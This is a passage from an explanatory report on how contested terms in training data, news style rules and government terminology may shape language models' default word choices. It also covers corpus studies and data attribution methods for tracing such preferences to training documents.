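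The inference is weaker still for contested terms, as the figures on migration show. In the Pile, 459 documents supported restricting migration and 533 opposed it, for a score of −0.07. RefinedWeb was about as close to even, with 234 and 280. In a fine-tuning set, the counts were 17 and 87, for a score of −0.67. Two of the pretraining corpora therefore hardly lean either way on migration, the issue with the best-known pair of contested terms. If a base model strongly prefers "undocumented", the balance of opinion in such text is a poor explanation. The kind of prose in which each word appears, as in the invented corpus, is a better candidate.

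### Searching for particular subjects

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, studied a larger set of narrower questions, drawn from 32 U.S. Supreme Court cases for which a survey had measured public agreement with the ruling. They searched five corpora by keyword for each case. For a case on lethal injection, search terms including "capital punishment" and the names of the parties returned 206 documents from Dolma, the corpus of an earlier Olmo model. Llama 3 70B then rated how much each document supported the ruling.

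Two tuned versions of that Olmo model correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither correlated significantly with the survey answers of the general public, Democrats or Republicans. This suggests that the model and the corpus share more than a left-wing tilt, which should have made both resemble the Democrats. But six of the eight models in the study correlated significantly with Dolma, whether or not their developers had used it, including GPT-4o, whose training data are secret. The study therefore has the same difficulty separating a model's own corpus from web text at large.

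Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' answers and the data from later training stages, whereas Ceron and colleagues found correlations above 0.9. The results may differ because fine-tuning sets contain some material on welfare or the environment but very little on individual court cases.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 15 political topics in C4, a web corpus that Google used for several of its earlier models. Text on social subjects such as abortion and LGBTQ rights leaned clearly progressive, while text on economic subjects was fairly balanced. If wording followed the same pattern, a model might have a one-sided vocabulary for abortion and a mixed one for taxes. In RefinedWeb, however, Ceron and colleagues counted almost three documents opposing free-market policies for every one supporting them. The two studies define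 economic topics differently, which may be enough to explain the conflicting results.

Studies that use this kind of keyword search find documents on a subject and then assess their stance. They don't count how often each competing name for the subject appears, and the choice of keywords can bias the result. A search for "estate tax" would miss articles that say only "death tax", which a study of vocabulary needs to include.

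### Text from particular publishers

Publishers differ in their wording, so tracing text to its publisher helps explain which terms a corpus contains. A dataset listed on Google Dataset Search collects phrases that help predict which newspaper an article came from, such as "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant." Newsroom rules are one cause of these differences. Whatever the cause, the ratio of the two terms in a corpus depends partly on how much of its text comes from each newspaper.

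The most complete case concerns Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced text scripted or curated by the Chinese government from training data to the answers of commercial models. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for documents sharing runs of five words with known state material. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. For a question about a Chinese leader, the 24% figure matters more, for the same reason that the explanatory articles matter more than the total in the invented corpus.

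In one test, Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models supplied the expected second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. They had evidently retained some official phrasing word for word. The test doesn't show that the models would use the phrases unprompted, which is what a default requires.

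The other tests measured how favorable the answers were. Human raters who didn't know the source judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's main language were also more favorable to its government if its press was less free.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used collection of web text, and its multilingual sequel. They counted editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian but only 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the one Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different corpora and different methods. Li and colleagues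 counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues matched the text wherever it appeared. Some of the gap probably comes from official text that other sites reprint. If so, blocking state media websites would leave much of their vocabulary in the corpus.

State media made up only 0.19% of English web text in 2025, and their share is shrinking. But government-controlled outlets supplied 93% of those state media pages in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. Under the 2022 classification, which treated some outlets differently, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The latest jump happened mainly because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web text, while controlled outlets mostly did not. A newspaper that blocks these programs can reduce its influence on a model's vocabulary.

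The Chinese case also offers some evidence on how the form of a prompt affects which publisher's language a model uses. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 questions to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English. State propaganda was most common in the answers to simplified Chinese questions, less common with traditional Chinese and nearly absent in English. The team also reports that the model amplified terms aligned with Beijing's usage in its Chinese answers. One would expect this if the script signals which body of text the answer should resemble. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, with an accuracy of about 80% in a pilot test, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.

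On Taiwan's sovereignty, however, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model showed more bias toward Beijing's position in English than in Chinese, by 40 percentage points. The mix of pretraining text would predict the opposite. The study raises the possibility that the developer deliberately tuned the English answers, but calls this speculative. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to infer a model's leanings in a language directly from the pretraining text in that language.

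### Training on chosen text

Unlike correlations, experiments that change the training text can show causes. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports an early one, in which Feng, Park and colleagues further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on six text collections of similar size. The collections were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. Only the added text differed between versions of each model. The researchers then gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

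Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. But most shifts were small. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. Feng and colleagues take the small shifts as a sign that the leanings a model acquires in its original pretraining are hard to change.

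Waight and colleagues found a seemingly larger effect when they trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the new version gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original when the questions were in Chinese. The two results are compatible because the 80% measures how often the new answer was more favorable, not by how much, so a small shift in nearly every answer would be enough to produce it.

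Both experiments add text at the end of training. The same documents might have less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens from the start. Xu and colleagues say that such studies leave out the initial pretraining, where most of a model's leanings form. Neither experiment counted rival names, though doing so would take fairly little compute. A researcher could take several thousand news articles, replace every "illegal immigrant" with "undocumented immigrant" in one copy, train the same base model on each copy, and compare the log-odds. The stance of the articles would stay almost the same, so any difference would come from the word.

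### Filtering, duplicates and repetition

Filtering web pages, deleting duplicates and repeating the best material can each change the proportions from which a model learns its words.

If a quality filter keeps 80% of the explanatory articles in the invented corpus and 20% of the comment threads, the corpus is left with 160 uses of "undocumented" and 200 of "illegal", and the overall log-odds rise from −0.9 to −0.2. The log-odds within the articles are still 1.1. The answer to an ambiguous prompt changes because articles now supply 160 of the 360 uses, compared with 200 of 1,200 before. A filter that favored some articles over others could also change the proportions within the articles.

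Comparing Olmo's two pretraining corpora gives some idea of what selection does. Dolmino 3, the more selective one, has almost the same left-to-right ratio as Dolma 3, and the two sets of stance scores correlate at 0.994. But the share of documents from left-leaning news outlets falls from 1.09% to 0.10%, and the share from right-leaning ones from 0.20% to 0.02%. Ceron and colleagues use such figures to argue that curation has little effect on a corpus's broad political direction. Its effect on vocabulary could be larger. If a term appears mainly in newspapers, far less of the text in the last part of pretraining comes from that term's main source. Part of the drop must come from the other material in Dolmino 3, such as model-written questions and answers, rather than from filtering.

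A sentence printed once and copied to a hundred sites counts a hundred times. FineWeb excludes copies within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Removing those as well would shrink the 118 million state media articles to 58 million, according to Li and colleagues, so the average article is in the data about twice. Removing copies lowers the weight of terms that are frequent because of reprinted text, such as a government statement or a news agency story that many papers carry, and raises the weight of terms that many people write independently.

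Repetition has the opposite effect and can greatly increase a small source's influence. Suppose that reference works supply 20 of the 200 uses in the explanatory articles, with 10 for each term. A developer who includes them seven times instead of once adds 60 uses of each term, bringing the totals to 210 for "undocumented" and 110 for "illegal". The log-odds in explanatory prose drop from 1.1 to 0.6. The default moves toward balance because these reference works use both terms equally. Repeating an encyclopedia whose house rule favors one term would move the default toward that term. The studies of state media and of Olmo's corpora measure documents, publishers and stance, so we can't tell from them how large such effects are for any real pair of terms.

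Anyone with enough computing power can count the terms in an open corpus like Dolma 3. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) offers an indirect method for models whose weights are public but whose training data are not. A statistical model learns to predict how often a name occurs in one language model's training data from that model's internal representation of the name. It can then make predictions for another language model without any counts from that model's data. It can also estimate how often two names, such as "John Lennon" and "The Beatles", occur together. For contested terms, joint counts would be more useful than totals, which give little information about the kind of text a term came from.

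## News style guides and official terminology

Reporters often can't choose between "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant" because most newsrooms have a style guide, a rulebook on wording, spelling and punctuation. Government agencies issue similar rules to their staff. When an editor changes an entry, the wording of thousands of later articles can change, and anyone can look up the date of the new entry.

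A news style guide's rule about wording could reach a language model by several routes. The model could learn from articles that reporters write under the rule, or from Wikipedia, whose editors rely on newspapers and have labeling rules of their own. Annotators could pick up the newspapers' vocabulary and reward the model for using it. A developer could also copy the rule into the model's instructions. Only the route through news articles has much evidence, most of it from one decision by the Associated Press (AP), which supplies stories to newspapers and broadcasters across the United States.

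### The "illegal immigrant" rule

On April 2, 2013, AP stopped approving "illegal immigrant". AP's announcement, Colford's *‘Illegal immigrant’ no more*, includes the full text of the new entry. It allows "illegal" for an action but not for a person, so "illegal immigration" remained acceptable. Writers could say that someone was living in a country "illegally or without legal permission". The entry also rules out "illegal alien", "illegals" and "undocumented", which AP had already rejected as imprecise. Kathleen Carroll, then the executive editor, explained that AP was already dropping labels for people elsewhere, for example by preferring "diagnosed with schizophrenia" to "schizophrenic".

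AP's rules therefore excluded both of the usual names, but few newspapers followed them to the letter. USA Today dropped "illegal immigrant" eight days after AP but accepted "undocumented immigrant" and "unauthorized immigrant", according to the staff memo in LexisNexis' *USA Today Drops the I-Word* (2013). The Los Angeles Times changed its rule in May. Since 1995 it had recommended replacing "illegal aliens" with "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented immigrants", but it now called those phrases "highly politicized" in a memo printed by The Blaze (2013). The New York Times only urged its writers to consider alternatives, as Poynter (2013) reported. The San Antonio Express-News had given up the term five years before AP.

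At the end of the following year, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal still preferred "illegal immigrant", according to CJR's *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ or something else?* (2014). The term also kept appearing in AP copy, which a spokesman attributed to lapses. One Detroit Free Press article used "illegal immigrants" in its online headline and "undocumented" in the story and the web address. An editor at the Naples Daily News, which chose "undocumented", called AP's longer wording "odd".

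Pew Research Center's *‘Illegal,’ ‘undocumented,’ ‘unauthorized’* (2013) counted uses of 19 terms in almost 9,000 newspaper articles from four two-week periods when immigration legislation was in the news. In the last period, which began 13 days after AP's announcement, "illegal immigrant" made up 49% of those uses and "undocumented immigrant" 14%. A model that learned its words only from that period's articles would say "illegal immigrant" by default.

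However, Pew's counts are poor evidence of the AP rule's effect. The share of "illegal immigrant" fell from 62% in 2002 to 30% in 2007, but was higher in 2013, just after the ban, than in 2007. The combined share of the four main terms containing "illegal" was also falling long before the ban, from 82% in 1996 to 60% in 2007, and was 57% in 2013. Isolating the rule's effect requires knowing what newspapers would have printed without it.

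### Separating the rule from the trend

Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, estimated this by comparing outlets that relied heavily on AP with outlets that didn't. If the country's vocabulary was shifting anyway, both groups should have shifted. An extra drop among the heavy users of AP copy would point to the rule. In simplified form, the regression is

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + β · (Postₜ × APᵢ) + eᵢₜ

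Among outlet i's articles in month t that use "immigrant", yᵢₜ is the percentage that use "illegal immigrant". The term aᵢ captures lasting differences between outlets, and bₜ captures whatever affected all of them in the same month, such as a bill in Congress. Postₜ is 1 after the ban and 0 before it, APᵢ measures the outlet's earlier reliance on AP, and eᵢₜ is the remaining error. The coefficient β is the extra change associated with reliance on AP.

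To measure that reliance, Djourelova compared each article's headline and first paragraph with the previous day's AP stories. She counted the article as copied if more than half of that text matched in runs of five words. She couldn't rely on credits because newspapers often reprint AP text without naming the agency. Even among articles whose opening was nearly identical to an AP story, no more than 60% credited it.

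The *Online Appendix* (Djourelova, 2023) reports a simple version of the test that splits outlets at the median by their reliance on AP. Use of "illegal immigrant" fell by 7.2 percentage points more among the outlets that relied more on AP, or 4.5 points more when only daily print newspapers are counted. These effects were substantial relative to the averages before the ban, which were about 25% for all outlets and 30% for daily newspapers. An earlier version of the paper, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2020), put the relative decline at 28%.

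The true effect of the ban may be larger, because a paper that prints little AP copy may still follow the AP Stylebook, and any resulting change there would count as part of the general trend. Across all outlets, the average fell from about 25% before the ban to 14% after it. The method can't determine how much of that general decline AP caused.

Copied articles accounted for about three quarters of the extra decline in the full sample and nearly all of it in daily newspapers, so the rule spread mainly because newspapers reprinted AP's text. There is much less evidence that their own reporters changed their habits. The most left-leaning quarter of papers may be an exception, but the evidence for that is weak.

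Because the rule spread mostly through copies, a developer who deletes duplicates from a corpus also removes much of the effect that Djourelova measured.

After the ban, AP mostly stopped mentioning legal status directly instead of replacing "illegal" with "undocumented", according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *The power of word choice* (2023). Phrases such as "in the country illegally" did become more common in outlets that relied on AP, but the increase was less than a fifth of the decline in "illegal immigrant". A model trained on such articles would more often write just "immigrants", which a count of free answers would classify as "neither".

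Djourelova also used Gentzkow and Shapiro's method to score how closely the outlets' immigration coverage resembled Republican or Democratic speech. Coverage in the outlets that relied on AP became more like Democratic speech. The shift disappeared when she excluded "illegal immigrant" and its substitutes, so it came from the ban on that one phrase and not from a wider change in language.

### What happened to readers' views

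Djourelova then used a large election survey to compare people's views in counties whose newspapers relied more on AP with views in counties whose newspapers relied less. After the ban, an increase of one standard deviation in reliance on AP was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in support for more border security, or about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

The effect was concentrated among moderates with little exposure to immigrants. Views on health care and gay marriage didn't move, which makes it less likely that these counties were simply becoming more liberal. She also found no such effect when she substituted reliance on Reuters, which changed its immigration wording only in 2014, and less abruptly.

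The evidence that the wording changed opinions is good, but the change was small. The evidence also mostly concerns the effect of removing "illegal", not the merits of "undocumented". YouGov's list experiment is consistent with this, since people responded more warmly to plain "immigrants" than to either of the longer names, though "immigrants" there included people with legal status.

### How the wording could get into a model

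Djourelova's study examines how AP's rule affected the wording of newspaper articles. The best evidence that wording passes from articles into models comes from Chinese state media, not AP. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models could complete some distinctive phrases from those outlets, so the wording of a centrally managed press can survive training. No published study seems to have traced AP's rule through to a model's answers.

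A language model could pick up newspaper style indirectly, through Wikipedia. Wikipedia's manual of style advises editors to avoid contentious labels, such as "cult" or "terrorist", unless reliable sources widely use them for the subject, and then to attribute them. Its policy on article titles generally favors the name most common in reliable English-language sources. Major newspapers count as reliable sources, so a change in their usage can eventually justify a change on Wikipedia.

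Wikipedia is a tiny part of a corpus like Olmo 3's, but its influence could be greater than its size suggests, because other sites copy its text and it resembles the explanatory prose that people ask chatbots for. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a measurement of how Wikipedia's labeling rules affect the nouns a model uses.

An annotator who has read AP copy for a decade may well find "illegal immigrant" jarring and mark down an answer that uses it. Djourelova's survey results don't establish this, since they measure readers' opinions on policy, not the words they use.

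A newsroom's rule would most directly affect a model's wording if a developer copied it into its annotator guidelines, constitution or system prompt. There is no clear public evidence that any developer has done this, though unpublished guidelines could contain such a rule. AP and OpenAI announced a partnership in 2023, but a partnership can give a developer access to articles without making the AP Stylebook part of a model's instructions.

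A developer that did adopt the Stylebook would have to keep up with its revisions. The 58th edition came out in May 2026, and ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list* (2026) describes revised entries on subjects from "accident" to "woke" but does not mention immigration terms. The Stylebook's editor, Anna Jo Bratton, said AP watches common usage when deciding on changes. The Stylebook therefore reflects common usage as well as influencing it, and a model could agree with the Stylebook because both follow ordinary English.

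### Official terms that changed and changed back

The U.S. government has reversed its immigration vocabulary twice since 2021. On April 19, 2021, the acting head of Customs and Border Protection gave staff a table of replacement terms in *Updated Terminology for CBP Communications and Materials* (Miller, 2021). "Alien" became "noncitizen or migrant", and "illegal alien" became "undocumented noncitizen", "undocumented individual" or "migrant". Staff could still use the statutory terms in legal documents. Immigration and Customs Enforcement issued a similar memo, according to a CBS News report on the two agencies' new vocabulary, and the immigration courts followed in July.

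The Trump administration restored the old words within days of taking office in January 2025. In a January 21 memo, ICE told employees to write "alien" instead of "noncitizen", according to Axios (2025). Another memo, dated March 31, replaced "undocumented alien" with "illegal alien" and "international student" with "foreign student" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Trump administration resumes using the word alien to describe noncitizens*). The administration has since launched a website called Aliens.gov (Kaur, 2026, *Trump’s new ‘Aliens’ website exploits UFO intrigue to demean immigrants*).

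The immigration courts stopped requiring "noncitizen" on January 29, 2025, though staff may still use it. One reason their acting director gave in *Cancellation of Policy Memorandum 21-27* (Owen, 2025) was that "noncitizen" and "alien" aren't legal synonyms. A person born in American Samoa is a U.S. national but not a citizen, and so is a "noncitizen" but not an "alien". Another was that the 2021 rule had never covered most of the government's legal writing. "Alien" had remained in federal prosecutors' indictment templates and in the statutes.

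Government text therefore contains two vocabularies, and which one appears depends partly on the date and partly on the type of document. A model that has learned this pattern might write "alien" when explaining a statute and "noncitizen" when drafting something like a press release from 2022. Whether models behave this way remains untested.

### The Gulf of Mexico

In 2025, the Associated Press (AP) and the U.S. government chose different names for the Gulf of Mexico. President Trump ordered the change to "Gulf of America" on January 20, his first day in office, and it took effect on February 10, according to NPR (2025). Endicott noted in *Microsoft confirms it will change name of Gulf of Mexico* that Microsoft followed the federal names database on Bing Maps for users in the United States. AP announced on January 23 that it would keep the original name while acknowledging the new one. AP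 noted on its *AP Style Blog* that the order has no authority outside the United States and that the old name is over 400 years old.

The White House responded by barring AP from the Oval Office and Air Force One. In April a federal judge ordered it to restore AP's access (Associated Press, *AP wins reinstatement to White House events*, 2025), and the White House appealed (The Map Room, *A Patient Gulf of Mexico Explainer*). Companies also differed in their reports to investors, where ConocoPhillips kept "Gulf of Mexico" and Chevron adopted "Gulf of America" (Bloomberg Law, *America or Mexico?*, 2025). Text written since the renaming therefore contains both names, and the choice partly reflects who is writing.

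Chatbots have mostly kept the old name, judging by a small test from the software vendor Opper. It asked 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the body of water south of Louisiana, and all of them picked "Gulf of Mexico". Qwen 3.5 added that "Gulf of America" is not a recognized geographic name, which is wrong for U.S. government use. Choosing the right answer from a list is different from using a name unprompted, which limits what one can infer from the test. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats a name as a question of correctness, asking models whether "the Persian Gulf" is the correct description of a body of water bordering Iran.

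AP's decision may have contributed to the result, but the age of the old name could explain it alone. Suppose a tenth of a corpus's mentions of the gulf date from after the order, and half of those use the new name. "Gulf of America" then makes up 5% of all mentions, and its log-odds are about −2.9. A rule affects only later writing, so it can take years for the new usage to outweigh the existing text. A prompt clearly from 2026 could still lead the model to use the newer name.

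### Dated rules as natural experiments

Rule changes take effect on known dates and some outlets ignore them, so researchers could study language models the way Djourelova studied newspapers. This would be a *natural experiment*, in which someone outside the study makes the change that researchers would otherwise have to make. The method is standard in economics, but no published study seems to have tried it on a language model.

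A researcher could test the effect of the AP rule by training four small models from scratch that differ only in their training text. Two would use articles from outlets that relied on AP, one from before April 2013 and the other from after. The other two would use articles from the same two periods, but from outlets that kept "illegal immigrant". The researcher should measure the probability of "illegal" before "immigrants", not the log-odds of "illegal" against "undocumented", because AP banned both words and mostly did not replace them.

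In an invented result, that probability falls from 0.30 to 0.12 between the two models trained on AP-reliant outlets, and from 0.32 to 0.26 between the other two. The estimated effect of the rule is

(0.12 − 0.30) − (0.26 − 0.32) = −0.12

or 12 percentage points. Without the second pair of models, the researcher would have credited the rule with all 18.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups of outlets would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Reuters is a useful control for 2013 but a worse one later, since its own wording began to change in 2014. The reason for the rule also matters. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Illegal immigrant’*, an AP editor described it as part of a routine update, unrelated to pressure from advocates, whereas CJR thought it was clearly a concession to them. If advocates were also lobbying the newspapers that relied most on AP, the comparison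 would attribute some of their influence to the rule.

The Gulf dispute makes it possible to test AP's influence using existing models, because developers have released models with training data from before and after January 2025. Older and newer models differ in many other ways, so the test needs to compare two names within each model. The same executive order renamed Denali as Mount McKinley. Poynter reported that AP accepted this change on the grounds that the president has authority over the mountain's name but not over an international body of water. If AP's style has an influence of its own, newer models should have moved further toward "Mount McKinley" than toward "Gulf of America". The comparison is complicated by older text, where "McKinley" is already common because it was the mountain's official name until 2015.

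The government's reversal on "alien" may offer the cleanest comparison. Steady drift in language could explain a move from "alien" to "noncitizen" after 2021, but not a sudden return in 2025. Federal indictments, which kept "alien" throughout, could serve as the control. A researcher would have to sort documents by when they were written, not when they were collected, because a 2026 web crawl also picks up 2022 press releases that are still online.

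## Tracing a word choice to particular training documents

*Data attribution* means estimating which training examples caused a given output or made it more likely. Here, it would explain a model's default preference for one term over its rival. Any document in the training data could have contributed to that preference, including documents that contain neither term. Comparing models trained on newspapers from before and after a style rule could show that the rule changed the models' word choices, but it wouldn't identify the articles responsible.

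### Retraining without the suspect documents

The most direct test is to remove the suspect documents, retrain the model the same way, and measure how much the log-odds change. Faster methods try to predict this change without retraining, so the retraining result is the standard for judging them.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran such tests on grammar and facts. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a given feature. One feature was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. The largest model preferred the grammatical sentence in 86% of test pairs when trained on the full corpus, but when trained without those sentences it did so in only 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

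The result was different for facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1%, so many of the correct answers evidently didn't depend on them. A preference between contested terms could follow either pattern. To find out, it would be useful to remove the documents from one publisher or of one kind, but uninformative to remove every document that contains "undocumented", because the model would then have no such word to use.

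One rerun is rarely enough because training has random elements, such as the order of the documents. Two models trained on the same data therefore differ slightly, and that difference can easily exceed the effect of a single document. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of a small GPT-2 model. Each of 50 random starting points required one model trained on all the data and 50 trained with an example removed. The grammar study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its attributions by retraining.

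For a model like Olmo 3, at $2.75 million per run, testing 50 documents without any repeats would cost about $140 million.

### Matching the text of an answer

The cheapest alternative is to look for parts of the answer in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo models. Its input is a model's answer, and it works in five steps:

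1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain rare words. For a typical answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
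4. It merges overlapping stretches, and also excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and the answer, giving rare words more weight.

The tool highlights the stretches of the answer that match training documents and lists those documents next to it. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, including the data for fine-tuning and preference training, in about 4.5 seconds.

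These steps work much better for distinctive phrases than for ordinary nouns. On its own, "undocumented immigrants" is so short and common that it would rarely survive the second step. It could survive as part of a longer stretch, such as "undocumented immigrants who graduated from a Texas high school", but the tool would then show documents that contain the whole stretch. Those documents may have had little to do with the choice of noun, which could appear in a million others. The tool also can't show how documents that use "illegal" affected the default, because an answer that uses "undocumented" doesn't match them at that word.

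Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that verbatim matches don't explain how a model combined several sources. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an Olmo 2 model's answers in a test of moral judgments and found only about 1% of the copied tokens in its decision, compared with 86% in its intermediate reasoning and 12% in its explanation.

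The search index behind OLMoTrace may be more useful for studying contested terms than the tool itself. The index can count how often any string appears in the training data, so a researcher could compare the counts for "thousands of undocumented immigrants" and "thousands of illegal immigrants", then do the same with many other opening words. This would show which term usually follows words like those in the prompt, but not which documents influenced the model's choice of term.

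### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document without retraining. It needs the finished model, the document z and a query q, which is a piece of text whose probability the researcher wants to explain. The score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each of the model's internal numbers. ∇L(z) is the gradient for the document, and ∇L(q) is the gradient for the query. The raised T turns the query's list from a column into a row so that the two lists can be multiplied entry by entry and the products added up.

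H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves as the internal numbers change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to changes that barely affect the loss on the rest of the training data, since a single document can push the model further in those directions. If a document's score is positive, removing it should make the query less probable, and the predicted rise in the query's loss is the score divided by the number of training documents.

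To aim the formula at a term pair, a researcher replaces the query's loss with the difference in log-probability between the two terms after the same opening words:

φ = log p("undocumented") − log p("illegal")

This is the log-odds. The score of a document becomes

influence(z, φ) = ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability that the model gives to the document. A positive score now means that the document pushes the model toward "undocumented", and a negative score that it pushes toward "illegal". A document that makes both terms more likely by the same proportion, perhaps because it is about immigration, gets a score of zero. Sindlinger and colleagues use the same idea under the name "influence contrast", scoring each document against two nearly identical sentences and subtracting one score from the other.

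The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would lower the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with a billion internal numbers, it would have a billion rows and a billion columns. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three shortcuts. GradSim leaves the Hessian out, while TrackStar and K-FAC approximate it in different ways.

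They then checked what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the feature the model had learned from the removed data. The best results were 86% for one grammatical construction, about 50% for two others, 30% for reflexive pronouns and 35% for facts.

The reflexive pronouns are the closest parallel to a contested term pair, because the test sentences can differ in a single word, as in "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A simple ranking by shared words scored 100% on the pronoun test. Finding documents that contain a given word doesn't require gradients, so influence functions are only worth the extra computation if they can rank those documents correctly or find relevant ones without the word. Some of the apparent misses may be relevant documents that lack the word. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match pronouns to nouns, and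 an article that contains neither "undocumented" nor "illegal" could likewise affect the kind of prose in which a model uses each.

Other misses come from the method. The team adjusted the scores to stop documents with very large gradients from dominating, but this gave too much weight to fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." It might also give too much weight to headlines. The adjusted scores can rank documents, but their sum no longer predicts the effect of removing a group of documents.

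Some attribution methods have trouble with longer documents because they average over every token, although only a few tokens carry the relevant information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, a close relative of K-FAC. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%.

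The usual loss makes this worse, because a token's gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives it. If a model gives "undocumented" a probability of 0.95 at some point in an article, the factor is 0.05, so the word adds little to the article's gradient. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using the log-odds of the token against all other tokens combined. They also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the two changes raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

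A method can recover the documents that state a fact without predicting what happens when they are removed, so the team also retrained models on a separate set of facts. Removing EK-FAC's highest-ranked documents lowered accuracy by 30% with the standard score and by 46% with the two changes. For contested terms, a researcher could go further and score only the places where either term occurs, but this would miss documents that contain neither.

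### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. Trajectory methods instead follow a document's effect through the training run, starting from the update in which the model learned from it. They need a record of the run, including the order of the documents, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the model's internal numbers at many points.

If the model learned from document z at step s of a run that ended at step T, a standard estimate of how much the query's final loss would rise without that one use of z is

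η_s ∇L_T(q)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L_s(z)

The subscripts mark the training step, η is the learning rate, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The gradient on the right represents the document's effect on the model at step s. Each bracketed factor carries that effect through one later update, and the gradient on the left converts the result into a change in the final loss. Substituting −φ for the query's loss gives the estimated drop in the log-odds of a term pair. The estimate covers one use of a document, so a page that the developer repeated seven times needs seven calculations.

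Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this formula assumes plain gradient descent, in which each update depends only on the current gradient and the learning rate. But most developers use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. The team derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with the results of leaving out single examples and retraining. The table shows the rank correlations (1 would mean identical orderings) across three learning rates in each setting.

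| Model | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple image classifier | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.72 |
| Convolutional image classifier | 0.09 to 0.79 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.33 |

The highest correlations came from the lowest learning rates. The remaining error arises because the formula assumes that each update responds linearly to small changes, and it grows with the number of updates after the document. Documents from early in pretraining are therefore the hardest to score. For Olmo 3, scores would be more reliable for the last part of training than for the trillions of tokens before it, where much of a word preference may form. The models tested had at most about a billion parameters and went through short runs of further training, so errors over a full pretraining run could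 be much larger.

### Aiming at a direction inside the model

The highest-scoring documents for a single test sentence often share little with it beyond wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the sentence's probability with the strength of a concept inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A concept direction v is a set of weights for those numbers, chosen so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present.

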